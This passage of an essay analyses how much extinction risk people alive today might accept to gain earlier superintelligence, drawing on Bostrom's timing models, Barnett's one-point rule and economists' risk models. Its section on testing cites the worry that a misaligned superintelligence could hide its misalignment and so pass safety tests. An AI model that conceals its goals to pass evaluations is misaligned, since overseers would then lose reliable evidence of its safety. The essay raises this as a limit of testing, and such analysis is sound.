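Barnett's two example trades are far from this threshold. The one-year delay he would accept cuts the risk at twelve times the required rate, and the ten-year delay he would refuse cuts it at about an eighth of the required rate, so many people who disagree about AI policy could agree with him on both.

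### How many of the deaths AI would prevent

Barnett's sum treats everyone who dies during a pause as a victim of the pause. Some of them would have died anyway, because AI would not have found a treatment or because they were hit by a car. A better estimate is

extra deaths = D × s × d

where s is the share of deaths that AI-driven medicine would prevent. The required cut in risk then becomes s × D / N for each year of delay.

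For a high value of s, suppose AI ended almost all disease. Noncommunicable diseases, infections, poor nutrition and complications of pregnancy and birth account for about 93% of deaths, so s could be around 0.9. For a low value, suppose AI prevented a quarter of deaths from cardiovascular disease and cancer but no other deaths. Those two causes account for half of all deaths, so s would be 0.125.

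| Assumption | s | Extra deaths from a ten-year delay | Cut in risk needed per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death (Barnett's sum) | 1 | 680 million | 0.83 points |
| AI would end almost all disease | 0.9 | 612 million | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent a quarter of cardiovascular and cancer deaths | 0.125 | 85 million | 0.10 points |

With the low value, the trade that Barnett refuses would lose about as many lives as it saves. Ten years of delay would lose 85 million, and cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 82 million.

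The value of s is hard to estimate, partly because it should include only what the delayed systems would add. During a pause, doctors and scientists would keep working and could still use the AI tools they already had. Many of the deaths could also be prevented without AI. Most deaths of children under five are preventable with proven, low-cost measures, according to WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026). Scimex, a science news service, reports that researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study think tackling risks such as obesity and high blood sugar could prevent nearly half of all death and disability. Charlie Guthmann, a forum user, pointed out in a comment on Barnett's essay that people already know they shouldn't smoke, drink or be overweight, but many don't act on that knowledge.

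These facts lower s, but not by the full number of deaths that people could prevent today. A good obesity drug can help patients who weren't helped by years of advice, and AI might find more drugs like that. AI could also make poor countries rich enough to provide the care their children now lack.

The estimate also needs a correction for the chance that the launch kills everyone, since then nobody gets the new medicine. If launching now carries a catastrophe probability of p, the expected number of lives lost to delay is D × s × d × (1 − p). The correction makes almost no difference at Barnett's 2%, but it matters to people who think AI is very dangerous. At 50% it halves the expected loss, and with s = 1 the required cut in risk falls to about 0.4 percentage points a year.

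### If the cures come late

Guthmann also thought Barnett's death count ignored how long drugs take to develop. Even if AGI arrived in 2030, he expected it to have little effect on the drugs people use until the early 2040s. But a fixed lag between AI and cures does not reduce the number of lives lost by delaying AI.

Suppose cures always arrive ten years after the AI that finds them. If AI comes in 2026, the cures come in 2036. If governments delay AI until 2036, the cures come in 2046. The deaths caused by the delay would then fall in the ten years from 2036 to 2045, when the UN projects 806 million deaths. With no lag, they would fall in the ten years from 2026 to 2035, when it projects 685 million. The lag therefore raises the number of lives lost to the delay by 18% for any given s.

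The lag does change who those people are. If child deaths stayed at 4.9 million a year, about 49 million of the 806 million would be children under five, none of whom had been born when governments made the decision. Someone who counts only existing people must leave these children out, and a longer lag means leaving out more people. They must also leave out some of the deaths from AI. The UN projects about 1.3 billion births between 2026 and 2035, and a catastrophe that killed everyone in 2036 would kill those children too.

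A delay in AI could also delay cures by less than its full length if the lag between AI and cures became shorter in the meantime. Suppose governments used a ten-year pause to reform clinical trials and build factories, so that cures followed AI after seven years instead of ten. Patients would then get the cures seven years later than without the pause, so d in the formula should be seven. But the same reforms would also save lives without a pause, so they count in favor of a pause only if the pause causes them.

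People in poor countries have often waited much longer for treatment than it takes to develop a drug. Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with effective drug combinations in 1996. More than a million people in Africa still died of it in 2000, and 435,000 in 2019, according to the Pan American Health Organization's release *WHO reveals leading causes of death and disability worldwide*. Tuberculosis and malaria, both curable for decades, were still among the ten leading causes of death in low-income countries in 2023. WHO also found that pneumonia and similar infections killed more than 350,000 people in those countries every year from 2000 to 2023, with no clear decline. Deaths there from diarrhoeal diseases, however, fell by about half.

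If a new treatment takes 20 years to reach a village, inventing it ten years later still deprives the village of ten years of treatment. Delay therefore harms the poor even when delivery is slow, though more of the people who would benefit have not been born yet. Where a treatment never arrives, s is lower.

### Counting years of life

A count of deaths gives the same weight to a newborn and a ninety-year-old. Health researchers often count years of life lost instead, meaning how many more years each person could have expected to live. A baby who dies loses some seventy years, while a woman who dies of a stroke at 85 loses perhaps six. By this measure, neonatal disorders are the largest cause of loss in most years, according to *Global mortality patterns shift as COVID-19 recedes*, although heart disease kills far more people.

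This greatly changes the calculation if AI brings only ordinary cures. Someone saved from a heart attack in old age might live another ten years before dying of something else. A catastrophe would kill people of all ages, who have about 40 years left on average. A death that medicine fails to prevent would then count for a quarter as much as a death in the catastrophe, and every threshold in the table would fall by a factor of four. With the low value of s, a delay would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only 0.03 points a year.

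The answer is different if AI can stop ageing. Barnett noted in the debate that if AI-driven medicine would greatly extend the human lifespan, deaths from old age are comparable to deaths in war in years of life lost. An 85-year-old who lived to receive such treatment might have centuries ahead of her, just like a child. If she died a year before it arrived, she would lose as much as the child would lose in an AI catastrophe, so each death would count equally again.

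The one-point rule therefore depends on medicine that can reverse ageing, not only on cures for particular diseases. Without such medicine, a high value of s is hard to believe anyway, because someone who survives cancer at 85 will soon die of another disease. Greatly extending life is also the most speculative part of the medical case for AI.

### Young and old

The one-point rule is an average over people with very different chances of dying soon. Barnett's critic, then in their mid-twenties, said that slowing AI was very good for them from a purely selfish point of view, since they were unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years. They would have been much more opposed to a slowdown if they had expected to die of old age within five years.

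Barnett replied that a typical 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, according to actuarial figures for 2019. He thought this was comparable to his own chance of being killed by AI over the next 20 years. He also thought AI would make life much better if it went well, so he was not convinced that a pause was in a young man's interest.

A 4.3% risk of death over 20 years is about 0.2% a year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths at once, a 25-year-old man should welcome a delay that cut the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.2 points a year. That is a quarter of the threshold for the whole world. The critic later estimated their own 20-year risk at 1.5% to 3%. Only 0.5 to 1 point of that came from chronic illness, where AI would probably help most, and the rest came mainly from accidents and suicide. If AI prevented only the deaths from chronic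 illness, their threshold would be no more than 0.05 points a year.

Many people in their early eighties have a 5% chance of dying in the next year. For them, the same reasoning gives a threshold of five percentage points a year. A pause that is very good for a student could therefore be very bad for the student's grandmother.

The oldest people have the most to lose from a delay only if the cures come quickly. If they take ten years to arrive, most people now in their eighties will die first, whether or not governments delay AI. A further ten-year delay would then do the most harm to people now in their late sixties and seventies, many of whom would live to 2036 but not to 2046.

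Barnett also asked whether the critic had any old relatives they cared about. That's a fair question, but Bostrom points out that while a young person may prefer an earlier launch for a grandparent's sake, an old person may prefer a later one for a grandchild's. He thinks the two effects might roughly cancel out.

Bostrom applies a constant mortality hazard of 2.5% a year to everyone, which greatly overstates how many lives a short delay would take. In a population of 8.2 billion, that hazard would mean about 205 million deaths a year, three times the real number. It gives the right average number of years left, but most people alive today are at little risk of dying until they are much older.

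### Taking the gamble every year

Some opponents of the one-point rule argue that following it consistently would probably destroy humanity. If people accepted a 1% chance of extinction every year rather than delay a year, the chance of extinction within a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The 63% figure is misleading for a single launch. The rule compares launching now with launching later, and a world that has launched superintelligence and survived doesn't face the same choice again the next year. The figure would apply only if each new generation of AI brought a new danger of the same size.

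The rule can still recommend one very large gamble. Suppose launching now has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and waiting would lower that by 0.4 points a year, to 20% after fifty years. With s = 1, and after allowing for the chance that the launch fails, waiting is justified only if it lowers the risk by about 0.5 points a year, so under the rule AI should be launched at once. The UN projects 4.5 billion deaths over those fifty years, most of them among people alive today. If AI could have saved them all, waiting would on average leave fewer existing people alive than launching. Most people would still be horrified by the advice to launch. To reject it, they would have to doubt that AI could save all those people, give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcome, or care about people who do not exist yet.

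Defenders of the rule have a better answer for repeated gambles, because the risk it permits falls as the death rate falls. If the first advanced systems brought the death rate down to that of healthy people in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year, the rule would then permit only 0.07 percentage points of avoidable risk for each year of delay. Taking that much risk every year for a century would give a 7% chance of extinction instead of 63%.

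People could become more cautious even before the death rate fell. Bostrom notes that an improvement they could confidently foresee would already raise their life expectancy, so they would lose less by waiting. In his example, if people foresaw a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, they would lose less by waiting fifty years than they would by waiting ten years at present death rates.

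This answer depends on the medicine arriving. If developers launched a more powerful system every year for twenty years while death rates stayed the same, accepting a 1% risk of extinction each time would add up to an 18% chance. People who noticed that the cures were not coming should lower their estimate of s, which would also lower the threshold. But they might keep expecting the next system to deliver the cures, and so keep accepting the same risk.

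## How much risk existing people should accept: Bostrom's timing models

The one-point rule can show whether a particular delay is worth the lives lost during it, but not how long a delay should last. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom uses a series of models to look for the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected life. The simplest model is one line of arithmetic, and the later ones replace its cruder assumptions.

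### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small risk of dying each day that adds up over time. The operation could kill them, but if it works they gain many years in better health. The right decision depends on how they feel about risk, how much they care about distant years, how much better they would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. The models include a counterpart to each of these factors.

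The comparison is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, only later. In the version of the paper on his website, he calls it "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, he calls this "plausible".

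The surgery analogy fits one person better than humanity. When a patient dies in surgery, everyone else lives on, but a failed AI launch would kill everyone, including healthy people, and leave nobody to have children. On a person-affecting view, the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of the people in it, so the calculation does not count it as a separate loss.

### Now or never

Suppose the only choices are to launch superintelligence today or never to launch it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone gets the mortality hazard of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a catastrophe probability of x, launching gives more expected years if

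(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The break-even risk depends heavily on whether AI can stop ageing, but little on exactly how long people would then live. If success brought only 400 years, the break-even risk would still be 90%. If it added just 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom also allows for a better quality of life after AGI. If life were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 67% with 60 years and to almost 99% with 1,400.

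The break-even risk stays high even if life extension is unlikely. Suppose a successful launch had a one in ten chance of bringing 1,400 years of life and otherwise brought 60. The average would be 194 years, and the break-even risk would be 79%. Because the calculation uses expected value, a small chance of a very large gain can determine the result.

### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, because safety researchers may be able to make a later launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, p0 is the catastrophe probability of a launch today, and research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. After t years the risk is p0·e^(−r·t), where r = −ln(1 − g). The mortality hazard is m0 = 1/40 before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400 after a successful one. A person's expected remaining years are then

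E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

The first term is the time an average person lives before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

To find the best date, consider waiting a little longer when the risk stands at p. Research lowers the risk at a rate of r·p a year. Meanwhile people die at a rate of m0, and each death loses a long life if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − p. Those who wait also get some ordinary life in the meantime, and one such year is worth a fraction m1 of a 1,400-year life. The gains and losses balance when

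r·p + m1 = m0 × (1 − p), so p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

People should therefore wait until the risk falls to that level and then launch. Starting from p0, this takes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the risk is already below the launch level, the best time to launch is now. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year (g = 10%), r is about 0.105 and the launch level is 18.6%. The best wait is then 0.7 years from a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. If research removed half the remaining risk each year, the wait from 50% would be 3.9 years. If it removed only 1% a year, the launch level would be 69%, so people facing a 50% risk should launch immediately.

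| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk is down to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

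(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who recalculated it on LessWrong found the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Both very fast and very slow research shorten the wait. Fast research removes most of the danger within a few years, so there is little reason to wait longer. Slow research lowers the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If it cuts the risk by 1% a year, a 50% risk falls by only half a percentage point in the first year, while 2.5% of people die. The longest waits come when the risk starts very high and research is slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

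Most of these waits are short, but the risk at launch is often high. At 10% progress, people would launch with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

That result is highly sensitive to the constant mortality hazard, because the balance depends on how many people die during the next year of waiting. With the real death rate of about 0.83% instead of 2.5%, the launch level at 10% progress falls from 18.6% to about 7%, and the wait when starting from a 20% risk grows from eight months to about ten years. At 50% progress, the same wait grows from 2.6 years to about four. Bostrom's conclusion that existing people should usually accept only short delays is therefore weaker than his tables suggest.

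In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had earlier considered the same question for humanity as a whole. In that model, the danger of waiting is that some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation before superintelligence can protect it. Even from humanity's perspective, Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Each of them faces death from old age as well as the risks to civilisation, so waiting is more dangerous for them.

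### Discounting, quality of life and caution

The basic model gives a year of life in the distant future the same value as next year. Many people care less about a benefit simply because it is further away, and Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as valuable. If research could not reduce the risk, the break-even risk would be 44% instead of 97%.

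A 3% discount rate is a strong assumption about how people value their own lives. At that rate, a 30-year-old would care less than a quarter as much about a year of life at 80 as about the present year. Someone who thinks that unreasonable should use a lower rate, and will usually want to launch sooner.

Bostrom next adds the hope that life after AGI will be better. He measures outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year for more the better it is. If life after AGI is twice as good, the best launch date moves earlier, because waiting means spending longer in the worse life. But with 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below 34%. Above that level, a short wait is better because the improvement in people's chances of reaching the good life outweighs the loss from the delay.

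A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how good life would be after AGI. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after AGI is no better than life now. If life after AGI is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life soon.

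The models so far also treat people as indifferent to risk. Few people would flip a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. Bostrom represents their caution with the utility function

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

where x is a person's total of discounted QALYs and γ measures how quickly additional years lose value. He takes γ = 0.26 from studies in health economics. A person with that value would need about a 60% chance of winning before gambling their life to double it.

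The table adds the three changes one after another, so the last row includes all of them.

| Model | Starting risk 20%, progress 10% a year | Starting risk 50%, progress 10% a year | Starting risk 50%, progress 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good after AGI | none | 6.7 years | none |
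| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that these refinements move the launch date without changing the overall picture. That is fair for the column with a 50% risk and 10% progress, but less so for slow progress, where the recommended wait goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero depending on how people value the future. His caution is also fairly mild, since in the full model people who start from a 50% risk and make 10% progress a year still launch when the risk is 21%. The economist Charles Jones has studied a planner whose decisions depend much more on how fast extra benefits lose value.

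### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far, Bostrom has assumed that research makes the same proportional progress every year and that AGI is available from the start. He drops both assumptions by dividing the time before deployment into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and deployment.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of phase 2. Before then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on the real one. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, watch for failures as they slowly increase its abilities, and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow again because they will tackle the easiest problems first. He assumes that research removes the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first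 0.3 years, which would cut it by 30%. The rate then falls to 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

Suppose AGI is five years away and research makes 10% progress a year in the meantime. The best pause once AGI arrives is 3.6 months if a launch today would carry a 20% risk, 1.3 years if the risk would be 50%, and 3 years if it would be 80%. A long pause would be less attractive if near-AGI systems made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make bioweapons. In Bostrom's calculation, doubling the mortality hazard during phase 2 shortens the three-year pause to 1.3 years and leaves the other two unchanged.

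Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in Bostrom's results because they end exactly when he assumes progress slows. The advice to pause briefly therefore follows largely from the assumption of a short burst of progress. He gives sensible reasons to expect such a burst but has no measurements of its size or duration.

Bostrom then lets people shorten phase 1 as well. In the example with a 20% starting risk, the best plan is to get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. The launch would come 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before deploying it widely.

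On Bostrom's assumptions, hurrying to AGI would bring the launch forward by four years but add more than two percentage points of extinction risk. The risk at launch would be about 10.5% after hurrying and then pausing for 1.3 years, compared with about 8.2% if AGI took its full five years and the pause lasted 3.6 months. The example assumes that hurrying is dangerous only because it reduces research time. If competition also led developers to take fewer precautions, the added risk would be larger. The plan also works only if somebody can hold back a finished system long enough to use the burst of progress.

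### Launching on the evidence

In practice, nobody will know the exact probability of catastrophe. Bostrom's last model starts with seven equally likely values, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that the system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

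If AGI were available today, researchers would reach the first test in about two months, when their work had lowered the average risk estimate from 50% to 40%. They should then lower the estimate to about 24% if the system passed, or raise it to about 64% if it failed. A single test can identify a very dangerous system fairly well, but it cannot tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

With tests, people can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad, instead of fixing a date in advance. In the scenario with AGI five years away and 10% progress, this lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, where AGI is available now, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility rises in both cases because people stop delaying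 systems that look safe.

Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. The results also have to be reliable, and the mathematician Olle Häggström warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. Such a system would pass the tests far more often than Bostrom's rule implies, so a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety.

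### Extra weight for the worse off

The models average over everybody, but some people have stronger reasons to hurry. Old and sick people may not live to see a later, safer launch. Poor or miserable people have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that their view therefore favours an earlier launch than his main models do, but he doesn't calculate how much earlier.

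Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, so they have less time to wait. But his models give everyone the longer life as soon as the launch succeeds, whereas effective HIV treatment took many years to reach much of Africa. If the new medicine spread as slowly, poor people would share the full risk of an early launch and receive its benefits late.

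Age is harder to weigh, because people disagree about whether an old person is worse off than a young one. The old deserve extra weight, and the launch should come sooner, if the worse off are those with few years left, but the young deserve extra weight if the worse off are those who have lived few years so far. Bostrom rejects the second view. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less.

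Bostrom prefers to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people now around 80 may end up with the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and people much older than 80 have already lived longer than most. Giving extra weight to short lives would therefore favour an earlier launch in rich countries. In poor countries the result is unclear, because many children die young.

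The case for waiting is strongest on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that age adds little. Life extension then loses much of its benefit, while the young still risk losing the years they could normally expect. Bostrom suspects that people find this view attractive because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows that old people value their time more than others may assume, but not whether a healthy person's 500th year would be worth as much as their 50th. Most of the gain in Bostrom's basic model comes from years far beyond a normal lifespan.

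### Reading the 97% figure

Bostrom's 97% figure for the acceptable risk of killing everyone applies only when people must choose between launching now and never launching. If research can reduce the risk, in the timing model it is better to wait until the risk is much lower. Häggström objects that in some cases Bostrom's best choice is to launch immediately at a 95% risk. In those cases, either research makes no progress or life after AGI is so much better that slow progress is not worth waiting for.

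This reply does not remove the discomfort, because even in the fuller models the best policy is often to launch at a risk of 10% or 20%. The models also make a 20% chance of killing everyone equivalent to killing 20% of people for certain so that the rest can live for centuries. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous. Someone could defend the gamble as fairer, since everybody faces the same odds. But the certain sacrifice would leave survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares at all about humanity's survival has a reason to think the gamble is worse.

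These calculations also leave out fates worse than death. One commenter on LessWrong feared that powerful people might align AI with their own wishes and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a launch carried a 5% chance of 1,400 years as bad as ordinary life is good, the break-even risk of extinction would fall from 97% to 87%. A higher chance or a worse fate would lower it further.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality. The objection fails for chances below about 3%, because in the go/no-go model the gamble is worth taking only above that threshold. But under the model, an earlier generation offered a 10% chance should have taken it, and then probably nobody alive today would have been born.

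### Life extension without AGI

Another reader asked why Bostrom modelled safety progress in such detail but never estimated how likely medicine is to defeat ageing without AGI. The omission matters most in the go/no-go model, which assumes that people who refuse to launch AGI will die at the usual age. If an average person had a one in five chance of a 1,400-year life without AGI, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 78%, and with an even chance it would fall to 49%.

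Bostrom also considers a case where the mortality hazard drops to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI is available, even before it is deployed. If AGI were available now and the starting risk were 50%, this drop would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate were also cut to 1.5%. He thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely to come quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world. The same obstacles would slow the medicine that AGI discovered, but he models its benefits as starting on the day of a successful launch.

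Readers also suggested cryonics, preserving people's bodies or brains after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it worked, people who died during a delay could still benefit from a later launch. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. He thought there was a decent chance that existing preservation methods were good enough, but hardly anyone uses them. He also hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, and saw this as another reason to pause late rather than early.

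### Wishes beyond a longer life

The most damaging objection is that the models leave out some of what people want. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out on LessWrong that QALYs don't capture people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Häggström doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He regards overriding such preferences for people's own good as paternalism, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

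Bostrom replied that the paper already covers love for children, and that love for parents may roughly cancel this out. He added that AI could help people understand the world. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside and might never write. But a living person's wish that humanity survive is one of that person's own interests, so a person-affecting view can include it without giving weight to people who do not exist.

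The commenters disagreed about how strong that wish is. Habryka thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all living people stayed happy until they died. Another commenter replied that people show little concern for the distant future, since they are having fewer children and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. The commenter also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when the question was put in the simplest way.

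Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He thinks it may be one component of a more plausible and complex view, and that philosophers can learn from working out each component separately. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" without the conditions attached, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Working out what follows from a contested assumption is normal in philosophy, but Bostrom invites the misreading by stating flatly that surgery is the appropriate analogy, without adding that this holds only if nothing beyond the lives of existing people matters.

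Even a modest concern for humanity's survival would make the best wait much longer. One reader adjusted Bostrom's basic model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Across all the cases in Bostrom's table, it was never less than four years. Much smaller sacrifices can also reduce the risk considerably, because life expectancy changes little around the best date. In the same example, launching at once gives people 1,120 expected years of life. Waiting five years gives them 1,094, about 2% less, and lowers the chance of extinction from 20% to 12%.

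## What economists conclude when only the living count

Bostrom measures the gains from superintelligence mainly in years of life. Economists have mostly started with income and asked how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. Under their usual assumptions, the answer is a few percent at most, but it rises sharply if AI also helps people live longer.

### Risking extinction for a higher income

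In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an advanced AI. (He is not the Benjamin Jones who modelled the speed of research.) While the AI runs, consumption per person grows by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year also brings a 1% chance that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(0.1T), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.01T). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption then stays constant.

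The planner weighs the growth from one more year of AI against the lives it endangers, which requires a price for a year of life. Jones puts this at about $250,000 in the United States, or six times average yearly consumption. If v is that ratio, g the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the planner stops using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With a 2% risk, the limit is five years of consumption. Americans already value a year of life at more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

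The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to enjoy and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ = 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the American average. The average American's well-being is then 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

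| γ | Years the AI runs | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones leans towards the cautious rows. In a second model, the planner either launches the AI and faces a one-time risk of extinction at the start, or never launches it and consumption grows by 2% a year. If γ = 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. If γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption.

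Poorer people should accept more risk. Suppose someone consumes half as much as the average American and γ = 2. A year of life is then worth only 2.5 years of their consumption, so they would run even the AI with a 2% yearly risk. They would stop after about five and a half years, having accepted a 10% chance of extinction. The average American would accept none of that risk, but a single launch would impose it equally on both.

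These results depend heavily on the ceiling on well-being, which may be too low. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell. Unlimited wealth buys a better life today than it did a thousand years ago, because there are new medicines, foods and machines to spend it on. If AI invents more of them, the ceiling could rise, and growth would justify more risk.

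Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also model a planner who decides how much risk to take for faster growth. They too find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would give up a great deal to avoid extinction, and might prefer not to build the AI at all if some of the risk could not be removed.

### Risking extinction for a longer life

Jones gets very different numbers when AI also lowers mortality. If a successful launch halves the annual risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years.

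| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Almost all of the acceptable risk now comes from the longer life. Even with no growth in either case, the planner would accept 25%. (Without discounting, doubling everyone's life would justify a 50% risk, but Jones discounts the future at an effective 1% a year.)

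Extra years of life do not lose value as people get richer the way extra money does. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but another healthy year lets them enjoy everything they already have. Jones says that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". If an AI raised a person's yearly chance of dying in a catastrophe by one percentage point and lowered their chance of dying from disease by one point, their chance of surviving the year would not change, whatever their income. So as people get richer, they should accept less risk in exchange for more consumption, but about as much as before in exchange for a longer life.

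Jones's planner also counts people who will be born later. But the cutoffs depend only on the gap between the discount rate and the birth rate, and Jones sets that gap at 1%. A planner who cared only about people alive today and discounted their futures at 1% would therefore get the same cutoffs.

Jones's figures are far below Bostrom's 97% because Jones assumes a smaller medical gain and some discounting. With Bostrom's mortality hazards, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 69% even without economic growth. With a 3% discount rate it gives 44%, the same as Bostrom's model. The two models therefore evaluate the gamble in the same way but assume different health gains from AI.

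Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate to −0.45%, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because extinction then destroys more value. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. The 91% figure assumes the choice is now or never. If humanity could get the same medicine a century later at less risk, launching now would gain only a century of longer lives.

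### When waiting makes AI safer

Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if the risk can fall, and says his calculations apply once it can't fall any further. Houlden adds safety progress to the first model, along with 2% growth when the AI is off. The growth alone makes the planner more cautious, because people will get richer without the AI. With γ close to 1, the AI runs for 15 years instead of 37, and with γ = 2 it never runs.

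Houlden then tests a six-month pause before launching an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, assuming the pause lowers that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause does slightly more harm than good, because people have to wait for the growth. It helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. The gain can then reach 3.3% of the value of the whole future, while the losses in the other cases are around 0.4%.

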